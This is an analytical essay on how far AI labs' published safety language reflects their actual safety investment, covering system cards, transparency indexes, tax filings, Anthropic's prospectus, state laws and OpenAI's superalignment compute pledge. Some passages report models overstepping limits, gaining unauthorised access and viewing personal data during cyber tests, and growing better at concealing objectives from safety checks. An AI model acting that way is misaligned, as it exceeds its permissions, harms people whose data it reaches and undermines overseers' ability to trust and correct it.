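SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, had better access to GPT-6.2 Astra in some respects. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), OpenAI provided several versions, including one without biological safeguards. That version mattered because refusals may conceal a model's capabilities. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November, but only a week with the versions closest to launch, which it received on 6 November. OpenAI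 released the model four days after the final report.

SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with the separate classifiers that guard the finished product switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers might never have noticed the weakness. OpenAI still did extra work in response to the test, which is better evidence of safety investment than the test alone.

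SecureBio also published its own account on 2 December, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's summary. Such summaries can be brief or wrong. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the sections on evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research take up parts of at most five of the first 71 pages. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, changing the description of Eleos AI Research's findings to match the latest version of that group's report.

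### Tests that disappear

A lab may drop a test from its system cards because its model started doing badly on it, or because every model now does so well that the results are useless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* gives the second reason for adding new tests of whether a model produces forbidden content. The older tests had become "relatively saturated", so OpenAI built harder ones from cases that earlier models had handled poorly. The harder tests produced lower scores, which a reader comparing only the headline figures might have mistaken for a decline in safety.

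Saturation means something different when the test measures a dangerous ability. Getting nearly every question right on a test of forbidden content is some evidence that a model is safe, but if it does as well on a test of how to make a pathogen, the lab can no longer use that test to argue that the model is too weak to help. Dropping the pathogen test would remove bad news from the card, so a lab that replaces a test of this kind should report the old result once more alongside the new one.

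Scores on a test with the same name may not be comparable across system cards. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that figures for older models come from recent snapshots of them and may vary slightly from those in earlier cards. A reader can check how much this matters by comparing an older model's scores in two successive cards. If its score on a test rose from 80% to 88% between the cards, a score of 88% for the new model would not be evidence of progress.

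Cards also change after publication. Six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. It added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and clarified which tests it had created after training the model. Both additions make the card more candid. The second is important because a lab could have trained the model, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on tests that already existed. But people who read the card on launch day did not have this information.

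Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it, crediting the Center for AI Safety for its part in one evaluation and correcting several labels and a description of a result. Both labs listed their changes openly, but an analysis based on the corrected cards would make their launch-day reporting look better than it was.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

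*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is the longest-running attempt to score what AI companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes, about the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements and gave the companies a chance to respond.

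The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down). The method changed both times, so these scores don't show on their own that companies became much more open and then lost nearly all the gain. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Companies used the reports to disclose things they had never made public, which accounts for much of the rise.

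The fall in 2025 came mostly from a change in which companies the index covered. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 left, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined. The four new companies had an average score of only 21.5. Readers can calculate the effect of these changes from the published scores, although the 2024 average for the nine companies that stayed is approximate.

| Companies | Year | Average score |
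|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that stayed | 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine | 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 | 2025 | 41 |

The companies that left lowered the average by about three points, and the companies that joined lowered it by more than eight. Together, these changes account for about two-thirds of the 17-point fall. The nine companies that stayed lost five or six points on average.

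Some of that remaining loss must come from changes to the indicators. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and revised the rest, often to make them stricter. For example, they no longer gave a point for saying that a language model can generate text. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore score lower.

Scores also depend on how much companies cooperate with the researchers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the index's creators, reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and Mistral stopped submitting reports, so the researchers wrote theirs. The other seven lost only one or two points on average. Correspondence with the companies after the first round of scoring raised the 2025 average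 by 9.7 points, more than the nine companies had lost since 2024. A company could therefore lose several points by not assigning anyone to answer the researchers' emails.

The averages also hide large differences between companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Wan and colleagues found some cases in which a company had clearly stopped disclosing something. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. This omission made OpenAI less transparent, but it has little to do with safety.

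Only ten of the 100 indicators are in the categories covering a model's risks and the measures built into it to reduce them. Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied seven of these ten, and Google satisfied three. Anthropic and OpenAI lost far more points for secrecy about training data, computing power and other resources, where each scored at most three out of 34. A lab could withhold that information for commercial reasons and still publish excellent safety tests, so its overall score is a poor guide to its safety reporting.

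The index has one question directly relevant to safety investment, on how a company divides its compute among the teams that build and release a model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned the point for it in 2025. Anthropic's later 6% estimate is the kind of information that was missing.

### Late and missing cards

Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index tested their models for risks before release and published the results on time, and Google was not one of them. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) said this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

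Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that experts found too few details in the card to assess the model's risks, and that Google kept some safety findings for a separate audit.

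Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available, and that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would appear at regular intervals, including one "coming soon". Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page gives 17 June as the date of general availability. The April card was therefore two months early by Google's schedule, although Google's critics counted it as three weeks late.

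The critics have the better argument, because people were already using the model in March, and calling it experimental did not make it less capable. The delay shows only that Google was unwilling to hold back a release until the public could read about the model's risks. It doesn't show that the testing was late, since Google may have finished its tests before the release and taken three weeks to write them up.

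Other labs have handled previews differently. OpenAI, for example, published a card for GPT-5.6 before the model was generally available and said it would update the card when it was. A card can also leave out part of a model family. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version. Counting the days between a model's release and its card would not reveal this omission, because there was a card on the day of release.

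Google appears to have become more punctual in publishing model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date of each card's last update, and a card must have first appeared by then. The Gemini 3 Pro card was therefore public by 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model. But now that California's disclosure rules apply, publishing a card on time is weaker evidence of a lab's own priorities than it was in 2025.

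## Statements made under legal liability

Most of what labs write about safety carries little legal risk, but a false statement in a tax form, a prospectus or a California safety framework can lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit or a fine. Labs therefore check these documents carefully. But a lab can also protect itself by making fewer or vaguer claims, or by adding warnings, without changing how it treats safety.

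### OpenAI's mission in its tax forms

OpenAI's nonprofit has described its mission to the US tax authority for every year since 2016. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reproduces the texts.

| Tax years | Stated mission or goal | Safety wording | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "Advance digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole | "Help the world build safe AI technology" | First version, with a promise to share plans openly |
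| 2018–2019 | The same | The same | OpenAI dropped the promise of openness |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same | "We think" became "OpenAI believes" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "Goal" became "mission" |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same, plus "safely" | Minor edits |
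| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | OpenAI dropped "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained the word "safely". By the article's own texts, only the forms for 2022 and 2023 did. The older ones all mentioned "safe AI technology", though, so the 2024 form was still the first with no reference to safety in its mission statement. (The headline is also off by one, since six versions make five changes.)

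Sam Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 under penalty of perjury on 17 November 2025. About three weeks earlier, OpenAI had completed a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares in its business and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of them. The form already uses the nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation.

Gioino quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who drew attention to the edit, as saying that the changes "explicitly signal that OpenAI is making its profits a higher priority" than safety. Ebrahim also expects that the boards of the foundation and the company will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither organization's mission includes it.

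The mission wording that OpenAI began giving the tax authority in 2025 was already public. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". For years, OpenAI had given the tax authority a slightly different version. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "rephrased" its mission to serve the same goal. OpenAI wrote that about its reorganisation in 2019, which also suggests that the wording did not originate with the 2025 restructuring.

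The Charter goes on to say that OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI, and it has a section on long-term safety, but OpenAI copied only the opening into the tax form. Still, the deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI had come to care less about safety, because a company that restructures has an ordinary reason to make its legal documents match and would probably do so either way.

The rest of the form, if anything, suggests the opposite. In its account of the year's activities, OpenAI used "safe", "safely" or "safety" eleven times and repeated the old phrase about AI that "safely benefits humanity". It also reported $7.6 million in grants, up from $2.6 million the year before. Some of that money funded safety and alignment research, though the total includes economic research and other causes.

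The other deletion in the 2024 form seems more informative. Until then, OpenAI had described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had just taken $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured, so the phrase had become hard to defend in a document signed under penalty of perjury. Removing it made the form more accurate. Those investment terms are better evidence for the view that OpenAI now puts profit first than the removal of "safely" is.

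Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger than the one about priorities, but the mission statement isn't the only text that binds the directors. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. This duty is firmer than any the word "safely" imposed, but the public has little way to see whether the directors follow it.

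### Anthropic's one change of purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. It doesn't file a Form 990, but its certificate of incorporation includes its purpose. Willison (2026) compared versions of the certificate that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021, Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 used "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Anthropic gave the same purpose on the cover of its prospectus in October 2026.

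"Long term" may be meant to acknowledge people who worry about humanity's distant future, or it may just be a shorter phrase. Neither version of Anthropic's legal purpose contains the word "safe". If the test is whether that word appears, as it was when OpenAI's edit made news, then Anthropic's legal purpose has never included safety, and OpenAI's 2023 text was more safety-minded. Few people who follow the companies would rank OpenAI above Anthropic on safety because of this wording.

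A public benefit corporation's stated purpose has some legal force. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance their duties if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public cannot sue on these grounds, even though the purpose is meant to benefit them.

### Why a prospectus is full of warnings

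A company selling shares for the first time has to describe the main risks to the investment in a section of its prospectus called "risk factors". Buyers can sue if the prospectus omits a material fact, so the company's lawyers have a strong incentive to include every risk they can think of. Courts have also long accepted that a clear enough warning can defeat a claim that an optimistic forecast misled investors.

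Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would lead to a $1 billion claim that a paragraph of warning could defeat. The paragraph is worth $1 million to the company on average and takes a lawyer a few hours to write. The same arithmetic justifies hundreds of other paragraphs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, discourages generic warnings and requires a summary when the risk factors section exceeds 15 pages, but writing a summary is little work compared with the protection the warnings provide.

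A false safety claim can support a lawsuit if it is specific, such as a promise that independent experts test every model. Vague claims usually can't, because courts regard them as the kind of thing every company says. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna partly because it found the company's statements about integrity and compliance too generic for investors to rely on. A lab's lawyers can therefore leave "we are committed to safety" unchanged, but will want to check any sentence that contains a number carefully.

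Legal liability forces companies to disclose some facts. A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders proceed with claims against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that left its warnings about privacy failures unchanged after it had discovered one. Readers can therefore take a company's statement that something "has" occurred more seriously than its many statements that something "may" or "could" occur.

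Sometimes the law dictates the wording almost completely. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The SEC rule governing the announcement limits such notices to a few facts about the planned sale. The announcement does not mention safety, so a researcher counting safety words in Anthropic's posts would have to exclude it or record a meaningless zero.

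### What Anthropic told investors

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, while Nolan counts 94. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus.

The length of the risk factors is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, is second on Mills's chart with 50,400 words, but nobody thinks its products threaten humanity more than Meta's did. Ortutay's other comparison is with SpaceX, which has owned the AI lab xAI since February 2026 and used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors. At Anthropic's rate of about 750 words a page, that would be about 28,500 words, a little over half of Quantinuum's total. SpaceX also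 had to cover rockets and satellites in those pages.

It would be more useful to compare what SpaceX and Anthropic each told investors about the same danger, such as a model that acts against its instructions, than to compare page counts. SpaceX's section is shorter, but its length doesn't show a connection to the two or three full-time safety staff that Olson counted at xAI.

The content of Anthropic's warnings is more unusual than their length. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the main passage on existential risk, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic told investors that some people, including some of its own staff, fear a catastrophe, but avoided saying whether the company shares that fear.

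Other passages are plainer. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It admitted that users had already got around its safeguards. According to Mills, it also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

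These are admissions of fact, where legal liability does the most to make a prospectus accurate. They revealed less than they might seem to, because Anthropic had already written publicly about incidents in its cybersecurity tests and could hardly have then described such incidents to investors as hypothetical.

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This is one of the more informative warnings, but it is better evidence about the models than about Anthropic's priorities, because a company might disclose it to avoid a lawsuit but would not volunteer it to look careful.

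Anthropic was much less specific about safety investment. Ortutay quotes its statement that frontier AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment", which is an opinion about what such companies should do. Securities rules require a company to report its research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety. The 6% estimate that Anthropic had published a month earlier remains a better guide than anything the rules require it to tell shareholders.

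### How reporters and critics read the prospectus

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice". They disagree largely because they compare the filing with different things. Any mention of human extinction is remarkable in a prospectus, but the passage is tame compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Nolan notes, for example, that Dario Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

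An article on the site The State of AI argues that the prospectus changed how much weight such warnings carry. According to the article, existential risk was for five years "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because the topic helped set the company apart, but management can be held liable for what it states as risk factors.

The threat of a lawsuit makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the extinction warning in its prospectus. But such a warning also protects the company that gives it. A lab that thought extinction was a silly idea might still include one on its lawyers' advice if some of its researchers had said otherwise in public. A few weeks before the filing, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

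Semafor also reports that OpenAI has hired law firms for its own share sale. If OpenAI's prospectus becomes public, readers will have a rare chance to compare two labs writing for the same audience under the same law, though some differences will come from the lawyers rather than the labs' priorities.

### The same company in an essay

A month before the filing, Amodei (2026) addressed the general public in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which covers several of the same subjects in a very different tone.

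| Subject | Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from AI agents | In 6–12 months, a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Consequences | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, then worse | Harm to people, and to Anthropic's business and reputation |
| AI that builds better AI | "Must be pursued very carefully, if at all" | The core of the business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it |
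| Slowing down | Necessary, mostly through coordination | Only together with the rest of the industry, as Mowshowitz reads it |

The essay gives dates and sums of money where the prospectus uses "could". Judged by specificity, the usual test, the essay is the better document, probably because it carried much less legal risk. If no swarm has threatened the internet by next September, Amodei will have made a bad forecast, but the same forecast in a prospectus could have become evidence in a lawsuit.

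The difference in the third row is the hardest to explain as one of tone. Amodei warned that AI systems that improve AI could outrun people's ability to control them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this kind of self-improvement. Both can be true, and Anthropic acknowledged the tension in its risk factors, writing that its models might advance faster than its safety measures. But someone who read only the essay would think Anthropic was reluctant to take a path that the business plan makes seem unavoidable.

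The prospectus and Amodei's essay agree more about Anthropic acting alone than Mowshowitz's complaint suggests. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step by itself, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The other two steps depended on companies and governments coordinating, so the prospectus did not retreat from the essay on this point.

Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused the release of new advanced models, which went further than either document had promised. An investor who had relied on the prospectus would have underestimated how much delay the company would accept. This supports Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety", and it resembles greenhushing, done here to reassure investors. Alternatively, the company may have changed its mind in November.

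Amodei's language also varied outside print. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview that September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By this account, Amodei changed the subject to a departing employee's views, and the closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. So8res is a severe critic of the company, and people often answer badly on television. Still, within about two months, Amodei or Anthropic had published an alarming essay, given a soft answer on television and offered investors a lawyerly sentence. The differences between these statements cannot show that Anthropic's priorities changed.

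The essay is not always more exact than the prospectus. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks. Nobody could prove that false, even knowing the 6% figure, because "efforts" can include staff time and much else besides compute.

### AI risk in annual reports

Listed companies have to describe their main risks every year, so researchers can study these disclosures across many more companies than the AI labs alone. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 30,000 American annual reports from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% to 43%. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their own business.

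Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Many technology firms blamed wider harms on other people's misuse of AI and described their own part in general or hypothetical terms. The researchers also suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting technical limitations.

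The more important finding for AI labs is that none of the sentences was about dangerous capabilities, although the sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all have safety frameworks built around that subject. Google DeepMind had published its framework in May 2024, well before Alphabet filed its report for that year. Someone who trusted the annual report because Alphabet is legally liable for it would have missed a real programme of testing. Anthropic's statement about weapons departs from this pattern, and may be a sign that dangerous capabilities have since become material to investors.

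Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, similarly studied 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, close to the American figure. They also used a language model to grade how informative each passage was. A passage was boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in almost any report, such as a remark that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business. It was substantive if it explained how the harm could arise and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. One of their examples is a company that has set aside £5 million to make three AI systems comply with European law by a certain date.

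By this standard, only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed AI risk substantively, or roughly one in ten of those that mentioned it. That proportion has barely changed since 2023, while the number of mentions has risen sharply.

The figure probably makes the reports look a little worse than they are. Jaworski and Sutton graded each report by its most common kind of passage, so one with a single excellent paragraph and three vague ones counted as vague. Only about 11% of the reports that mentioned AI risk were graded as boilerplate. Nearly 80% named a particular risk, such as new regulation, but didn't explain how it might do harm or what the company was doing about it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call boilerplate common, but they didn't measure it.

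In the British data, stricter rules also seem to get companies to mention AI risks. Companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market must follow more demanding rules than those on AIM, its market for smaller firms. In 2025, 57.8% of main-market reports mentioned AI risk, against 6.4% of AIM reports. Main-market companies also use AI more, but that explains only part of the gap, because 30.4% of AIM reports described using it. The comparison is rough because the companies also differ in size and staff, and it doesn't show that the main-market reports were more truthful.

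The reports rarely describe actual harm. The model flagged only seven of the 9,821 as describing an incident caused by AI, and Jaworski and Sutton confirmed four after reading the passages. They list liability as one possible reason for the vagueness, along with inexperienced boards and a wish to show regulators that the company is aware of the issue.

One person labelled the passages used to check the classifier, and about 18% of the passages it marked as AI risk turned out to be something else. Those errors are too small to cast doubt on the fifteenfold rise in mentions. The 4.3% figure is less certain because separating moderate passages from substantive ones is a matter of judgement.

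### When a framework becomes a duty

Governments have begun to make safety frameworks enforceable, which changes how labs write them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets rules on frameworks and false statements. It also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law.

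Because each developer writes the framework it must follow, it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The ban on false statements doesn't prevent this, since a modest promise isn't false. Anthropic's separate compliance framework is a sensible response, but it means the text with the most legal force isn't the most informative about the company's aims.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When both laws apply, labs will have a reason to write one text that satisfies both states, and they will probably make some edits for that reason alone.

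The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories to that chapter must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so a lab may tell regulators a good deal that researchers studying its public language will not see.

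The possible fines are also much larger under the AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine a model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $67 billion a year. A fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. A fine of that size could make a careless lab more careful about what it tells regulators.

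Labs also try to influence these laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft shows that a lab can influence which of its own promises will be enforceable. It doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to escape regulation, since Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others.

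### Complaints and enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived people or hid its abilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

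OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could, and it had explained this reading in the model's system card.

Before SB 53, this dispute would have been about whether a company had kept its word. Now possible financial penalties and a finding of illegality depended on how to read one sentence, which OpenAI had written and then interpreted in its own favour. The obvious remedy is to rewrite the sentence to make the narrower meaning explicit. Someone comparing versions would see a weaker commitment, even if OpenAI treated its models exactly as before.

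The California attorney general's November lawsuit concerns OpenAI's reassurances about how securely it tested its models. Statements like these expose a lab to the most legal risk, and other labs' lawyers will presumably now review theirs more carefully. If such statements disappear from system cards next year, the lawsuit will be at least as good an explanation as a cut in testing.

Federal action has mostly concerned "AI washing", or exaggerated or misleading claims about a company's AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that relied on human workers far more than the company had disclosed. These cases concerned the extent of the companies' AI use, not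 its safety.

The same securities laws would cover a false claim about safety if it mattered to investors. Anthropic has had to consider this whenever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay since its shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days after trading began, he wrote that at many points the company had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The claim is flattering and may well be true, but it includes no dates or amounts, so a shareholder who doubted it would struggle to prove it false.

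## Promises checked against conduct

Some of the labs' safety promises are specific enough for outsiders to check. Researchers have audited many companies at once, mainly by reading what the companies publish. For a few promises, leaks, resignations and court testimony have shown what happened inside the lab, which is sometimes very different from what the audits found.

### The White House commitments

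In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models before release, protecting them from theft and studying AI's risks to society. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their commitments.

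The White House never specified what would count as keeping the commitments, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. They looked for answers in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on 75.6% of them, then settled the rest with their co-authors. Agreement was higher for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, probably because its researchers could write more precise questions.

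The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images although they don't make models that produce them. Without those marks, the average would be about 50%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the other results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria, and Amazon and Google can have met only one each, which makes 8 out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

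A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a lab that guards its weights well has good reason to keep the details secret. The scoring could also be lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

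One question comes close to measuring safety investment. To get the point for "empowering" its trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot start-up, passed. Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off, so Inflection's documents may have described a team that had mostly left.

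OpenAI failed that question but got the point for advancing AI safety research. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores. They therefore didn't count the most detailed evidence about OpenAI's safety resources, which the press had published seven months before the cut-off.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

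The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index draws on a wider range of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, its seven reviewers saw published documents, press reports and the companies' answers to a survey, all gathered by 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
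| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", based on a contrast between what the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say publicly and how their companies behave commercially and lobby on legislation. It does not compare the leaders' statements with the companies' staffing or compute.

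Critics object to both the graders and the evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. These reviewers may grade every company harshly, which would matter little for the ranking. But the ranking could also be distorted, because some indicators reward companies for sounding worried. One is whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because the index partly grades safety language, a match between a company's overall grade and its language would be weak evidence that the language reflects its conduct.

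Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. That is a fair point about safeguards on a finished product, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a safety framework, which it could do regardless of who runs its models.

The four companies that didn't answer the survey also have the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, or companies may get lower grades because they supplied less evidence. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, and the published grades don't show how much the missing survey contributed to the fall. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

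### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-documented gap between a lab's safety language and its safety investment began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale up its work, which would require "vast amounts of compute".

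OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This commitment was highly specific by the usual standard, since it named an actor, an amount and a period. A program that separates specific commitments from vague ones would probably have classified it as specific.

But OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team didn't know whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and three times as much in each year that followed. The table shows what share of OpenAI's total compute the effort would have received each year.

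| How OpenAI delivers the compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 units | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

OpenAI would have had 4,000 units over the four years. The promised "20%" would have been 2% of that on the most generous schedule and 0.5% on the others. The amounts would be larger if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, as some readers assumed at the time.

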